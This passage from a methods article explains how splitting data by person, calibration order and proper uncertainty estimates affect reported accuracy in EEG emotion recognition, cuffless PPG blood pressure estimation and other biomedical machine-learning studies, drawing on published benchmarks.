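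In one of the four exceptional tasks, telling left from right finger tapping, accuracy fell from 63.7% with shuffled trials to 51.4% with contiguous blocks, where chance is 50%. The proportions of left and right taps varied sharply between recording sessions, so with shuffled trials a model could recognise the session and guess its more common class. Contiguous blocks left the test sets badly unbalanced, which can itself lower accuracy, so that estimate isn't reliable either. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo provide both kinds of split and recommend neither for every purpose.

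The small average effect probably depends on how the experiments were designed. In the other 19 tasks, each block had close to the person's usual mix of classes, so a trial's neighbours often had a different label, and resembling them would do little to help predict the right one. The researchers had also filtered out slow drift and heartbeats, which can make neighbouring trials look alike. In recordings of walking, gestures or seizures, neighbouring segments usually have the same label, and the leak can be much larger.

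### Adding the test subjects' data in steps

Emotion recognition from EEG is an intermediate case. Each person supplies both positive and negative emotions, but all the segments from one viewing of a video have the same label. Published accuracies on DEAP, a popular dataset for this task, range from 67% to 99%. One team reported 86.9% with ten-fold cross-validation and 68.8% when it held out one person at a time, though the networks differed slightly between the two tests.

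*Sneaky emotions* (Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva, 2023) used DEAP to measure how accuracy rises as data from the test subjects enter the training set. DEAP contains EEG from 32 people who each watched 40 one-minute music video excerpts and rated how pleasant they felt. The researchers cut the recordings into segments of one, two or four seconds and trained a network to predict whether the rating was positive or negative.

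They began with five-fold cross-validation by subject, so each fold held 20% of the data, from six or seven people. They then divided each fold into a fixed test set, containing a share F of the whole dataset, and a pool containing the remaining 20% − F. The "data transfer rate" β is the fraction of the pool that they moved into training. At β = 0 this is an ordinary subject-level split. The test set stays the same as β rises, so a change in accuracy cannot come from easier test records.

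They repeated the procedure with folds that held out videos instead of people. The same β can mean very different amounts of data, depending on F, so it helps to calculate the share of the held-out fold that the model trains on:

share = β(20% − F) / 20%

| Held out | F | β | Share of the fold in training | Segment length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16% | 0 | 0% | 1 second | 0.50 |
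| People | 16% | 0.8 | 16% | 1 second | 0.75 |
| People | 4% | 0 | 0% | 2 seconds | 0.50 |
| People | 4% | 0.8 | 64% | 2 seconds | 0.86 |
| Videos | 16% | 0 | 0% | 2 seconds | 0.50 |
| Videos | 16% | 0.8 | 16% | 1 second | 0.73 |

The network did no better than guessing on new people, and always answering "positive" would have scored about 0.55. Accuracy rose steadily as β increased. An ordinary random split that holds out a fifth of the data for testing would put about 80% of each person's segments in training, more than in any row of the table.

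Shorter segments gave larger increases. Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues suggest this is partly because short segments provide more training examples and partly because those examples are more likely to resemble the test segments. Overlap had a similar effect, with overlapping four-second segments doing about as well as non-overlapping segments of one or two seconds.

The results for held-out videos help separate the two leaks. At β = 0, the training set included every test person's EEG from about 32 other videos, yet accuracy with two-second segments was only 0.50. Training on other recordings from the same person was apparently not enough for high accuracy. The increase at higher β more likely came from segments of the same viewing, which have the same label as the test segments and were recorded within the same minute. When the researchers trained on the earlier part of each viewing and tested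 on its last 12 seconds, accuracy reached 0.88.

Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues suggest that a short calibration session could help a device work for a new user, since a little of that person's data raised accuracy. Their result for new videos makes this doubtful, at least for this network, because a user would calibrate the device on some videos and then watch others, which is close to the test in which the network scored 0.50.

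## Blood pressure from pulse signals, where a device can be calibrated to its user

Smartwatches and fingertip sensors shine light into the skin and record how much the blood absorbs with each heartbeat. This signal is called a photoplethysmogram, or PPG. Researchers hope to estimate blood pressure from it, so that people could track their pressure all day without an inflating cuff. A model has to predict the systolic pressure, which is the peak of each beat, and the diastolic pressure, which is the low point between beats, both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

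A PPG does not measure pressure directly. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pulse wave also depends on arterial stiffness, temperature and the contact between sensor and skin, and that its relation to pressure differs from person to person. Most cuffless systems therefore need calibration, in which the user takes one or more cuff readings and the device adjusts its estimates to match. Because such a device is calibrated to its user, a fair test of it can include some of that user's own data.

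### How far a personal average goes

A person's blood pressure varies, but it stays near a personal level. *PulseDB* (Wang, Mohseni and colleagues, 2023) describes a public collection of 5.2 million ten-second segments from 5,361 hospital patients. The patients' average systolic pressures had a standard deviation of 17.15 mmHg, while the standard deviation of readings within a single patient averaged 11.87 mmHg.

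These two numbers are enough to estimate how accurate a program could be without using the pulse signal. If pressures are roughly normally distributed, always guessing the mean gives a mean absolute error of about 0.8 times the standard deviation.

| Guess | Spread around the guess (systolic) | Expected error, systolic | Expected error, diastolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's average | √(17.15² + 11.87²) = 20.9 mmHg | 16.6 mmHg | 10.0 mmHg |
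| The patient's own average | 11.87 mmHg | 9.5 mmHg | 5.2 mmHg |

Knowing who the patient is cuts the systolic error by 43%. A model that recognises patients from their pulse can get the same benefit, much as a model could with the severity scores in the Parkinson's telemonitoring data. A low error on known patients is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about blood pressure, unless the error is also lower than that from predicting each patient's own average.

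### Two test sets for one model

PulseDB combines recordings from intensive care in Boston and from surgery in Seoul. Wang and colleagues provide a training set with 360 segments from each of 2,506 patients, and two test sets. The "calibration-based" test set has 40 other segments from each of the training patients. The "calibration-free" test set has 400 segments from each of 279 new patients.

Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on PPG and ECG signals. After every pass through the training data, they measured its error on new patients and on patients it had trained on. The error on new patients began to rise within the first 20 passes, while the error on known patients kept falling.

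The calibration-based test poorly represents how a real device would be calibrated. Wang and colleagues drew the 40 test segments at random, so on average about half of a patient's training segments were recorded after a given test segment. The training data also include an hour of pressure readings per patient, taken directly from an artery. *Exploring the limitations of blood pressure estimation using the photoplethysmography signal* (2024) describes calibration as a preliminary step in which the user records a reference pulse signal and pressure with validated equipment. Someone setting up a watch at home would have only a few cuff readings.

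### What the pulse signal adds

*Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models on VitalDB, the surgical part of PulseDB. It also scored two baselines that ignore the pulse, one predicting the median pressure of all patients and the other each patient's own median. The table gives mean absolute errors in mmHg, with results for XResNet1d101, one of the deeper convolutional networks.

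| Prediction | Known patients, systolic | Known patients, diastolic | New patients, systolic | New patients, diastolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's median | 14.91 | 9.52 | 14.87 | 9.43 |
| The patient's own median | 10.72 | 5.78 | – | – |
| XResNet1d101 | 9.06 | 5.91 | 12.43 | 7.93 |

The network's systolic error was 39% lower than that of predicting everyone's median for known patients, but only 16% lower for new ones. For known patients, its systolic error was 15% lower than that of predicting each patient's own median, and its diastolic error was slightly higher.

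The best model on known patients had errors of 7.99 mmHg systolic and 5.09 mmHg diastolic, so it learned something beyond each patient's usual pressure. But predicting each patient's median gave a lower systolic error than nine of the 17 models and a lower diastolic error than at least 15. Without this baseline, most of the models could look successful.

Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), three members of the same team, ran another benchmark on both parts of PulseDB in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*. On known patients, XResNet1d101 had a systolic error of 9.43 mmHg, compared with 14.66 mmHg for LeNet1D, a much simpler network. On new patients, the errors were 13.97 and 13.88 mmHg, so the larger network no longer had an advantage. The researchers attribute its advantage on known patients partly to a capacity to memorise specific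 patients.

The researchers also tested the network trained for known patients on new ones. Its systolic error rose from 9.43 to 15.53 mmHg, not much better than the 16.48 mmHg from predicting the median for everyone. A second network, trained on some patients and selected on others, had an error of 13.97 mmHg on the same test, although both networks had about 800,000 training segments. The researchers kept the version of each network that did best on validation data. The first network's validation data came from patients it had trained on, so this selection probably favoured a version from late in training that had memorised more.

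### Calibration data have to come first

The same person may properly appear in both training and test data only if the device will be calibrated to its user, the calibration data were recorded before the test data, and the researchers report the score as performance on known users (Varoquaux's conditional expectation). They must not suggest that the score applies to a new user who skips calibration.

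A random split ignores this time order, as it did with the Parkinson's telemonitoring data. If a patient's pressure drops suddenly at noon, the model has training readings from before and after the drop, whereas a device in use at noon has only the earlier ones. Tae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Change Point-Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation*, define calibration data as data acquired before the prediction. They found that recalibrating at regular intervals was not enough for sudden changes, and they propose extra calibrations whenever the pulse signal changes abruptly.

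A patient's own average can contain information about the future. The own-median baseline on VitalDB had a systolic error of 10.72 mmHg, but it used readings from throughout an operation. In *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography*, Adewumi and Oladunni (2026) tested a baseline that a real device could use. They took three early readings from each of 227 VitalDB patients and predicted that the pressure would stay at that level, which gave a systolic error of 25.29 mmHg. Their model, which also used the pulse signal, time and patient details, reduced the error to 15.38 mmHg, no better than the 14.9 mmHg from predicting the group median for everyone in the PulseDB selection. The studies used different patients and segments, so the comparison is rough, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 11 and 25 mmHg.

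Some researchers still describe random splits as calibration. *Peak-Independent Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Using a Smart Sock* reports a proper test on new people and a "subject-calibrated" test, which it describes as letting the model observe a person's prior windows. But the second test uses k-fold cross-validation on individual windows, so the model also trains on windows recorded after the ones it is tested on.

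Consecutive segments from the same person make the problem worse. *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram* compared leaky and clean splits on several datasets. All three of its example models did better with the leak. The difference was largest in two datasets that have many consecutive segments per person, with blood pressure barely changing from one segment to the next.

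One of those datasets, a popular one from the UCI repository, has no patient identifiers, so nobody can reliably split it by person. Wang and colleagues found published counts of its patients ranging from 942 to 12,000, but the dataset remains in use. *From PPG to Blood Pressure at the Edge*, published in 2026, cut 500 of its recordings into windows that overlap by 75% and put a random 70% of the windows in the training set. Each window shares measurements with up to three windows on either side. The chance that all six neighbors land in the test set is about 0.3⁶, or less than one in a thousand, so nearly every test window would share measurements with a training window, even if exact duplicates were removed.

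### How to test a personal model

A developer can test calibration fairly by separating people first and then dividing each test person's recording by time:

1. Set aside the test people, and train and tune a general model on everyone else.
2. Calibrate the model to each test person with the first part of that person's recording.
3. Freeze the calibration and score the model on the rest of the recording, in order.
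4. Score a baseline that has the same calibration readings but no pulse signal.

Tae and colleagues describe two ways to do the calibration in the second step. Some systems update the model's weights for each user. Others keep the weights fixed and give the model the calibration signals and pressures as extra inputs, so that it can compare the current pulse with one at a known pressure. Fritzsche and Senner (2026), in *The role of dataset integrity, calibration and signal quality*, took the second approach, using each person's first three, six or nine segments as calibration inputs. They kept those segments out of training, validation and testing, and split the rest by person.

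Kilic, Nawar and colleagues (2026), in *Cylindrical Geodesic Flow Matching for Quasiperiodic Physiological Signal Transformation*, used an enrolment segment to adapt a model that reconstructs chest vibrations at the breastbone from a sensor at the collarbone. They split 24 sessions from 13 people so that no one appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They then adapted the model to each test session using its first 512 heartbeats (about seven minutes at 70 beats per minute) and tested it on the rest of the session.

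The enrolment beats came from rest and, where needed, the start of the first recovery period, while the test covered recoveries from later physical or mental stress. The test therefore included changes in the body that happened after calibration. The study also translated optical pulse signals between body sites, but tested this on new people without adaptation. It did not estimate blood pressure, so it illustrates the split but is not evidence about cuffless monitors.

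Adewumi and Oladunni applied much the same design to blood pressure, with 653 people from Aurora-BP, a dataset recorded with wearable sensors. For five-fold cross-validation, they assigned each person to a single fold. They calibrated the model with each person's first three cuff readings and scored it on 7,879 later ones, taken either within 44 minutes or on a return visit 21 to 33 hours later.

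Using the average of the three calibration readings as every prediction gave errors of 9.79 mmHg systolic and 6.77 mmHg diastolic. The main model reduced these to 7.70 and 6.14, but the pulse signal (PPG) contributed little of the improvement. In a matched comparison, a model with only the calibration readings, the time, and labels for posture and activity had errors of 7.92 and 6.26. Adding the PPG lowered them by 0.21 and 0.14 mmHg. The posture and activity labels came from the study's protocol, and a real device would have to detect both itself.

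The number of calibration readings matters too. If a person's readings varied independently around a fixed mean with standard deviation σ, the error from repeating the average of k readings would have a standard deviation of

σ√(1 + 1/k)

Going from one reading to three would then lower the error by 18%. In the Aurora-BP data, the error fell by only 7%, from 10.55 to 9.79 mmHg systolic. One likely reason is that readings from a single sitting share whatever was unusual about that sitting, so taking more of them does not cancel it out.

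Frequent recalibration can also make a device look accurate when most of that accuracy comes from the cuff readings. In an earlier analysis with 168 test subjects, Adewumi and Oladunni replaced the initial calibration with the most recent cuff reading, which could be only minutes old. This reduced the systolic error from 7.97 to 6.22 mmHg, which was 84% of the total improvement in their final model.

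### What validation standards ask about calibration

The usual standard for cuff devices, ISO 81060-2, tests how closely a device agrees with reference readings. According to Potail and colleagues, it commonly requires an average error within about 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of at most about 8 mmHg. It does not address dependence on calibration, and a device that had learned nothing from the pulse could meet part of it. In the VitalDB comparison by Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues, predicting each patient's own median gave an average diastolic error of zero. The published limits of agreement imply a standard deviation of 7.8 mmHg for diastolic pressure, which would meet the requirement, and 14.3 mmHg for systolic pressure, which would not.

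Other guidance is more specific to these devices. Potail and colleagues report that ISO 81060-3 covers continuous non-invasive monitors, including claims about trends and absolute pressure, and that IEEE 1708 covers wearable cuffless devices in several modes of use. The European Society of Hypertension recommends matching the validation procedure to what the device does and how it is calibrated.

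Potail and colleagues ask developers to report the number and type of calibration readings, how often the user must recalibrate, and how the error changes with time since calibration. The last item matters because medication, ageing or a looser strap can make an old calibration wrong while the device still displays plausible numbers. A study that ends with the calibration session cannot detect this drift. Potail and colleagues know of no public dataset that follows people for weeks or months with repeated reference readings, several types of device and records of skin tone. They consider such data necessary for studying both drift and bias between groups.

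## How to split data by person and state the uncertainty

Unlike a calibrated blood pressure monitor, most diagnostic models have to work on new people. Their developers can keep each person's records together, and keep the test people out of every decision, by working in this order:

1. Write down whose data the model is for. If it is for new people, hold out people. If it is for a known user's future recordings, use a chronological split.
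2. Choose the unit to hold out. If the study recruited relatives, who can share anatomy, a home and a recording device, hold out whole families. To claim that a model will work at new hospitals, hold out whole hospitals.
3. Make a table with one row per person and split that table first. Only then cut recordings into segments, make altered copies, fit the scaling and select features. Any step that learns from data should learn from the training people alone.
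4. Balance the classes by person. Each fold should have about the same share of patients and controls, counted as people and not as records.
5. Choose the settings, and decide when to stop training, on inner folds made from the training people. Del Pup and colleagues found that stopping on the test people raised EEG scores.
6. Fix everything, score the test people once, and save each prediction with the person's identifier.

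In outline, with five outer folds:

```
people = table with one row per person (id, diagnosis)

for repeat in 1..R:
    for test_ids in stratified_folds(people, k=5, seed=repeat):
        train = records whose person_id is not in test_ids
        test  = records whose person_id is in test_ids

        assert no person_id is missing
        assert set(train.person_id) ∩ set(test.person_id) is empty

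        settings = tune(train, inner folds by person_id)
        model    = fit(train, settings)    # includes scaling and feature selection
        save test.person_id, test.label, model.predict(test)
```

The assertions check the identifiers attached to the records because a faulty merge can put someone's recording on the wrong side of the split even when the two lists of people don't overlap. They cannot detect one person with two identifiers, such as the man who supplied recordings 201 and 202 in the MIT-BIH heartbeat data.

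### Why feature selection comes after the split

Selecting features with everyone's labels, including those of the people used for testing, can inflate a score even when each person has only one record. Datta and Miranda Soberanis demonstrated this with blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 controls. Each sample had 22,277 measurements of gene activity. They ranked the measurements by how much each differed between patients and controls, kept the top 50 and trained an elastic net.

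Ranking the probes on all 59 people before splitting gave an AUROC of 0.998. Repeating the ranking inside each training fold gave 0.711 (95% interval for the difference, 0.096 to 0.477). With so many probes, some will separate the two groups by chance, and including the test people in the ranking tends to select probes that happen to separate them too.

Ranking by variance, which doesn't use the diagnoses, caused no inflation (0.502 when done on everyone, 0.518 inside the folds). The main risk therefore comes from steps that use the labels. Still, fitting the other steps on training people takes little extra work, and readers then don't have to judge which ones are harmless.

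*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* gives another measurement of this leak. Its author, Nathael Altman, built detectors for a rare heart condition and selected their features once, on all the development data. For two of the models, he was able to repeat the selection inside every fold. Selecting features only once had inflated their average precision, a summary of precision across decision thresholds, by 0.114 and 0.130. Altman had also set aside one fold of 6,713 recordings, which he scored once, after fixing all choices. Selection therefore could not inflate the score of 0.595, but the score is imprecise because the fold had only 14 positive recordings.

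### How many people to hold out at a time

The main schemes differ in how much computation they need and in how they fail. In the table, n is the number of people, k the number of outer folds, j the number of inner folds and s the number of settings to compare.

| Scheme | Models to fit | Variance | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out | 1 | High in small studies, because few people are in the test set | An unusually easy or hard test group goes unnoticed |
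| Leave-one-subject-out | n | Uses everyone as a test subject, but single folds vary widely | No AUROC within a fold if each person has one diagnosis |
| Leave-N-subjects-out, in k folds | k | Uses everyone, but depends somewhat on the grouping | Trains on fewer people, and a fold can lack a class |
| Nested | k(js + 1) | Similar to its outer scheme | High cost, and unstable settings if the inner folds are small |

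Zeng and colleagues point out that the test samples in a single hold-out are independent, so ordinary paired tests are valid, but they advise against using a single hold-out for small samples because the result depends heavily on the split. When each person supplies many records, only the people are independent, so a statistical test must treat each person as one observation.

Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation trains each model on all but one person, which helps when people are scarce. To compute an AUROC, developers have to pool the predictions from all the folds, which can badly distort the result. For example, suppose there are 24 patients and 8 controls, and a model that has found nothing useful predicts the share of patients in its training data. That share is 23/31 (0.742) when the held-out person is a patient and 24/31 (0.774) when the held-out person is a control. Every control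 therefore gets a higher score than every patient, and the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Giving the two classes equal total weight in training removes this artefact, and using larger folds with the same mix of classes largely avoids it.

Holding out several people at a time takes less computation and usually lets you compute an AUROC in each fold. Testing every possible set of ten people from 72 would take about 536 billion runs. The documentation for scikit-learn's *GroupShuffleSplit* suggests 100 random draws of ten groups (here, people) instead. The draws can overlap, so some people will appear in test sets more often than others. The test size also refers to people, so the number of test records will vary if some people contributed far more than others.

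Nested cross-validation multiplies the number of models to fit. With 72 people, three inner folds and ten settings, nested leave-one-subject-out cross-validation fits 31 models for each held-out person (30 to choose the setting and one to test it), or 2,232 in total. Using five outer folds instead reduces the total to 155.

### The same hops under four schemes

*Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger, 2026) compared these schemes on 623 hops by 72 people who had had surgery to rebuild a knee ligament. Each person made 5 to 10 valid sideways hops on one leg while cameras and force plates recorded them. The task was to predict whether the person feared another injury, according to one questionnaire item. Half of the 72 did. The answer was the same for all of a person's hops, so this is a between-subject label.

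They tested ten classifiers on ten features. The table gives the overall accuracy of five of the classifiers. Always guessing the more common class would score 0.52. Extra trees, gradient boosting and LightGBM all combine many decision trees.

| Classifier | Record-level, 10 folds | Leave-one-subject-out | Subject-level, 3 folds | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
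| k-nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| LightGBM | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The record-level split inflated accuracy by 25 points for extra trees and 6 points for logistic regression. It also made extra trees look 21 points better than logistic regression, when the difference on new people was 2 points. Flexible classifiers gained the most, presumably because they can store what each person's hops look like.

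The three-fold scores were equal to or below the leave-one-subject-out scores for nine of the ten classifiers. Slightly lower scores make sense, because three folds leave 48 people for training, compared with 71 for leave-one-subject-out. The paper's text describes the three-fold scores as falling between the leave-one-subject-out and record-level scores, but its table contradicts this.

Karbalaie and colleagues tuned the classifiers only in the nested scheme and used fixed settings in the others. Nested scores were within 0.02 of the leave-one-subject-out scores. Because neither scheme tuned classifiers on the test people, this comparison cannot show how much such tuning would inflate a score, or that nesting is unnecessary.

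The scores in all four columns may also be too high because the team chose the ten features from 624 before any cross-validation, with a ranking that used the labels and was apparently computed on all 72 people. They argue that fixing the features in advance kept information from the test folds out of the comparison. Every scheme had the same features, so the comparison between schemes is reasonably fair, but the blood data show how much such a ranking can raise the scores themselves.

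Multiplying their training time per fold by the number of folds gives the cost of each scheme:

| Classifier | Record-level, 10 folds | Subject-level, 3 folds | Leave-one-subject-out | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 1.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 10 seconds | 34 seconds |
| LightGBM | 21 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.9 hours | 5.5 hours |

For most classifiers on a dataset of this size, computing time is no reason to avoid nesting. It matters much more for neural networks that take hours to train once.

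### Repeats that reuse the same folds

With few people, a subject-level score depends on which people share a fold, so developers often repeat the cross-validation and average the results. A common way to do this is to shuffle the rows before each repeat, but shuffling does not change the folds made by scikit-learn's GroupKFold, a widely used tool for splitting by person. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the voice data ten times and got the same people in the same folds every time.

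In the scikit-learn source code, GroupKFold by default counts each person's records, sorts people from most records to fewest, and puts each in turn into the fold with the fewest records so far. Shuffling rows doesn't change those counts, so ten "repeats" use the same partition ten times, and the spread of their scores doesn't measure how much the partition matters. In the voice data, different partitions gave AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.81, depending only on how the computer ordered people with equal numbers of recordings.

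The fix is to shuffle the people instead of the rows. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *GroupKFold*, version 1.6 added an option for this, which is off by default:

```
GroupKFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=repeat)
```

The value of `random_state` has to change with each repeat. With `shuffle=True`, `GroupKFold` gives each fold about the same number of people, regardless of how many records each person has, so some folds can have more records than others.

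For the voice data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis used a related tool, StratifiedGroupKFold, which also tries to balance the classes. With shuffling on, it gave them ten different partitions. The scikit-learn code sorts people by their class counts and shuffles only those who tie. Nearly everyone in the voice data had six or seven recordings, so many people tied. If everyone in a dataset has a single diagnosis and a different number of records, nobody ties, and the partition is the same every time.

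Splitting a table with one row per person, as in the outline above, avoids both problems. With any tool, developers can save the list of people in each fold and check that the lists differ between repeats.

### How precise is a score from 20 people?

Suppose a test set has 20 people with 150 segments each, and a model classifies 80% of the 3,000 segments correctly. The usual formula for the standard error treats the segments as independent:

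√(0.8 × 0.2 / 3,000) = 0.0073, or 0.7 percentage points

If the model tends to be right about some people and wrong about others, the segments are not independent and the true standard error is larger. To find out by how much, score each segment 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let σ² be the variance of these scores, m the number of segments per person, n the number of people, and ρ the correlation between two scores from the same person. The sum of one person's scores has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's accuracy:

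[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Averaging over n independent people divides this by n:

variance of the overall accuracy = (σ²/nm) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent segments. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of segments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent segments that would give the same variance.

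| Correlation within a person | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 189 | 2.9 points | ±5.7 points |
| 0.5 | 75.5 | 40 | 6.3 points | ±12.4 points |
| 1 | 150 | 20 | 8.9 points | ±17.5 points |

In the last row, the model gets either all or none of a person's segments right, so the 3,000 segments provide no more information than 20 independent ones would. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard error four times as large as the usual formula gives.

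At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the segments to 300 per person leaves the standard error at 6.3 points, while doubling the people to 40 reduces it to 4.5.

Developers do not need to know ρ to get the standard error. They can calculate each person's accuracy, take the standard deviation of those accuracies and divide by √n. In the hop study, the accuracy of extra trees had a standard deviation of 0.34 across people, so the standard error is 0.34/√72, or 4.0 points. Treating the 623 hops as independent would give 1.9. The difference implies a within-person correlation of about 0.45. (The calculation is approximate, because the 72 models share most of their training data and people made different numbers of hops.)

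The 95% interval for extra trees is therefore about 0.59 to 0.75, which includes the average accuracies of all ten classifiers. Ranking the classifiers separately for each person distinguishes them only slightly better. Extra trees had the best average rank under leave-one-subject-out, 5.19, compared with the 5.5 expected if all ten classifiers were equally good.

The same formula gives the number of test people to recruit. With a standard deviation of 0.34 between people, an interval of ±5 points would require about 180.

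### The bootstrap over people

The formula works for accuracy, which is an average over records, but AUROC and F1 are not simple averages. A bootstrap over people works for any of these scores:

1. Draw n people at random from the n test people, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the saved predictions for each person drawn. Someone drawn twice counts twice.
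3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

Resampling individual records instead would bring back the independence assumption and give an interval that is far too narrow.

To compare two models, developers can draw the same people for both and calculate the difference in each draw. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used this paired method to measure inflation in the Parkinson's data. They could compare record-level and subject-level cross-validation person by person because each produces one prediction for every recording, even though their folds differ.

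If only two of 20 test people are controls, about 12% of the draws will contain no controls, so their AUROC is undefined. Drawing patients and controls separately prevents this, but two controls are too few to estimate how much controls vary by any method. The intervals also tend to be too narrow when there are few people, by roughly 9% for an average over 20 people.

The bootstrap also doesn't refit the models, so it leaves out the variation that would come from training on different people. This may be one reason the bootstrap gave a narrower interval for the inflation than the fold scores did in the voice data.

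### Comparing models by their fold scores

Many researchers compare two models with an ordinary t-test on the models' scores across folds, although the folds share training data and so are not independent. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 210 biomedical studies in high-impact journals that used statistical tests on cross-validation results to compare models, and 204 (97%) ignored this dependence.

The simulations compared equally good models, so a valid test should find a difference at most 5% of the time. The ordinary tests found one about 19% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time after 30 rounds.

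The corrected resampled t-test, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003, allows for the overlap. Suppose there are J differences between fold scores, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation c. The variance of their average is σ²[c + (1 − c)/J]. The sample variance s² is too small, because on average it equals σ²(1 − c). Combining the two gives

variance of the average difference = s² · [1/J + c/(1 − c)]

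The ordinary t-test sets c to zero. One set of fold scores is not enough to estimate both c and σ², so the corrected test assumes that c equals the share of the data in each test fold. Then c/(1 − c) equals n_test/n_train, and the test statistic is

t = average difference / √(s² · [1/J + n_test/n_train])

With five folds repeated ten times, J is 50 and n_test/n_train is 0.25, so the correction makes the standard error 3.7 times as large. More repeats shrink 1/J but not n_test/n_train, so they alone can't make a trivial difference significant.

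The assumed correlation can be wrong. In one set of simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the corrected test produced too many false positives in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% of those with ten. In another set, it controlled the false positive rate.

They propose an alternative, SHARP, which estimates the correlation from the data. It randomly splits the dataset in half, runs a separate cross-validation on each half, and repeats this with new splits. The two results from each split share no data, so their difference shows how much a single result varies. SHARP controlled false positives in nearly all the simulations. But it compares models trained on half the data, and the model that does better at that size may not do better on the full dataset. For data with repeated records, all of a person's records would have to go in the same half.

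### When the dataset does not identify people

We can't use any of these methods without knowing which records belong to whom. Altman faced this problem in work on Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra electrical pathway makes part of the heart contract early. He combined two public ECG collections for a total of 66,951 recordings, 142 of which showed the condition.

PTB-XL, a German collection, has patient identifiers. Its 21,799 recordings come from 18,869 people, and Altman kept each person's recordings in one fold. The other collection, from hospitals in Shaoxing and Ningbo in China, has 45,152 recordings and no patient identifiers. The Shaoxing part has one recording per person by design, but the Ningbo part might include repeat visits. Altman had to treat each Chinese recording as if it came from a different person.

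He then checked this by comparing all 142 positive recordings with one another, about 10,000 pairs, using the typical beat and the start of its main wave. The early activation gives each patient's heartbeat a distinctive shape, so two recordings of one patient should look much alike. No pair was similar enough to count as a near-duplicate.

This makes a serious leak among the positive cases unlikely but does not rule it out. Altman acknowledges that two recordings from the same person made years apart may differ enough to go undetected. He also did not compare the negative recordings, which are far more numerous. A team using such a check could first try it on known same-person pairs, such as the repeat visits in PTB-XL, to measure how many it detects.

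Person identifiers missing from one version of a dataset are sometimes available elsewhere. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, could not check for repeat patients in PTB-XL because their version, from a 2021 competition, lacked the identifiers. The original release, which Altman used, includes them. File names can also contain identifiers. Datta and Miranda Soberanis recovered the speakers in the voice data from names such as "phon_R01_S01_1", where S01 identifies the speaker.

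Matching records by age, sex and recording date can reveal some duplicates. In a collection from Shandong, Leinonen and colleagues found 144 recordings whose details matched those of another recording, and 132 of these had identical signals. If the records can't be grouped by person, holding out a whole hospital is safer than a random split, provided that few patients visited more than one hospital.

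### What a subject-level split leaves unsolved

The people in the training and test sets of a subject-level split usually come from the same study. They share its hospitals, equipment and recruitment, and a model can learn from those too.

Altman trained a classifier to tell the German recordings from the Chinese ones, using only people without Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, and it reached an AUROC of 0.949. The syndrome was twice as common in the German collection (0.32% against 0.16%). A model that recognised only the collection and called every German recording positive would have an AUROC of about 0.58 for detecting the syndrome in new patients.

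Differences within one study can have a larger effect. In the blood data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis used codes in the file names to find two recruitment groups. One had 18 patients and 18 controls, and the other had 22 patients and one control. A classifier that used only a person's group would have an AUROC of about 0.75 for Parkinson's disease.

The blood measurements predicted the group with an AUROC of 0.906 (95% interval 0.759 to 1.000) among patients alone, where signs of the disease could not help. Within the balanced group, the measurements predicted the diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.838 (0.626 to 1.000), so the groups do not seem to explain all of the diagnostic signal. The interval is too wide to tell how much they explain.

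External validation tests a finished model, with its settings and decision threshold fixed, on people from a source that was not used in development. When a dataset covers several hospitals, developers can approximate this by holding out one hospital at a time. Leinonen and colleagues tested the approach on 103,438 ECGs from five sources, using four types of model to predict heart diagnoses. They trained each model on four sources, estimated its AUROC by cross-validation within those four, and compared the estimate with its AUROC on the fifth. The table shows the average error of the estimate. A positive number means the estimate was too high.

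| Model | Random folds | One source held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 |

For every model, random folds overestimated performance at a new source. Most of the data lacked patient identifiers, so some patients may have had recordings in more than one fold. But repeat recordings were a small minority where the numbers are known, so most of the overestimate probably comes from differences between sources.

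Holding out sources removed nearly all of the average error, but individual estimates were still typically off by 0.03 to 0.14, depending on the model. Five sources are a small sample of hospitals, just as five people would be a small sample of patients, and more ECGs from the same five sources would not change that.

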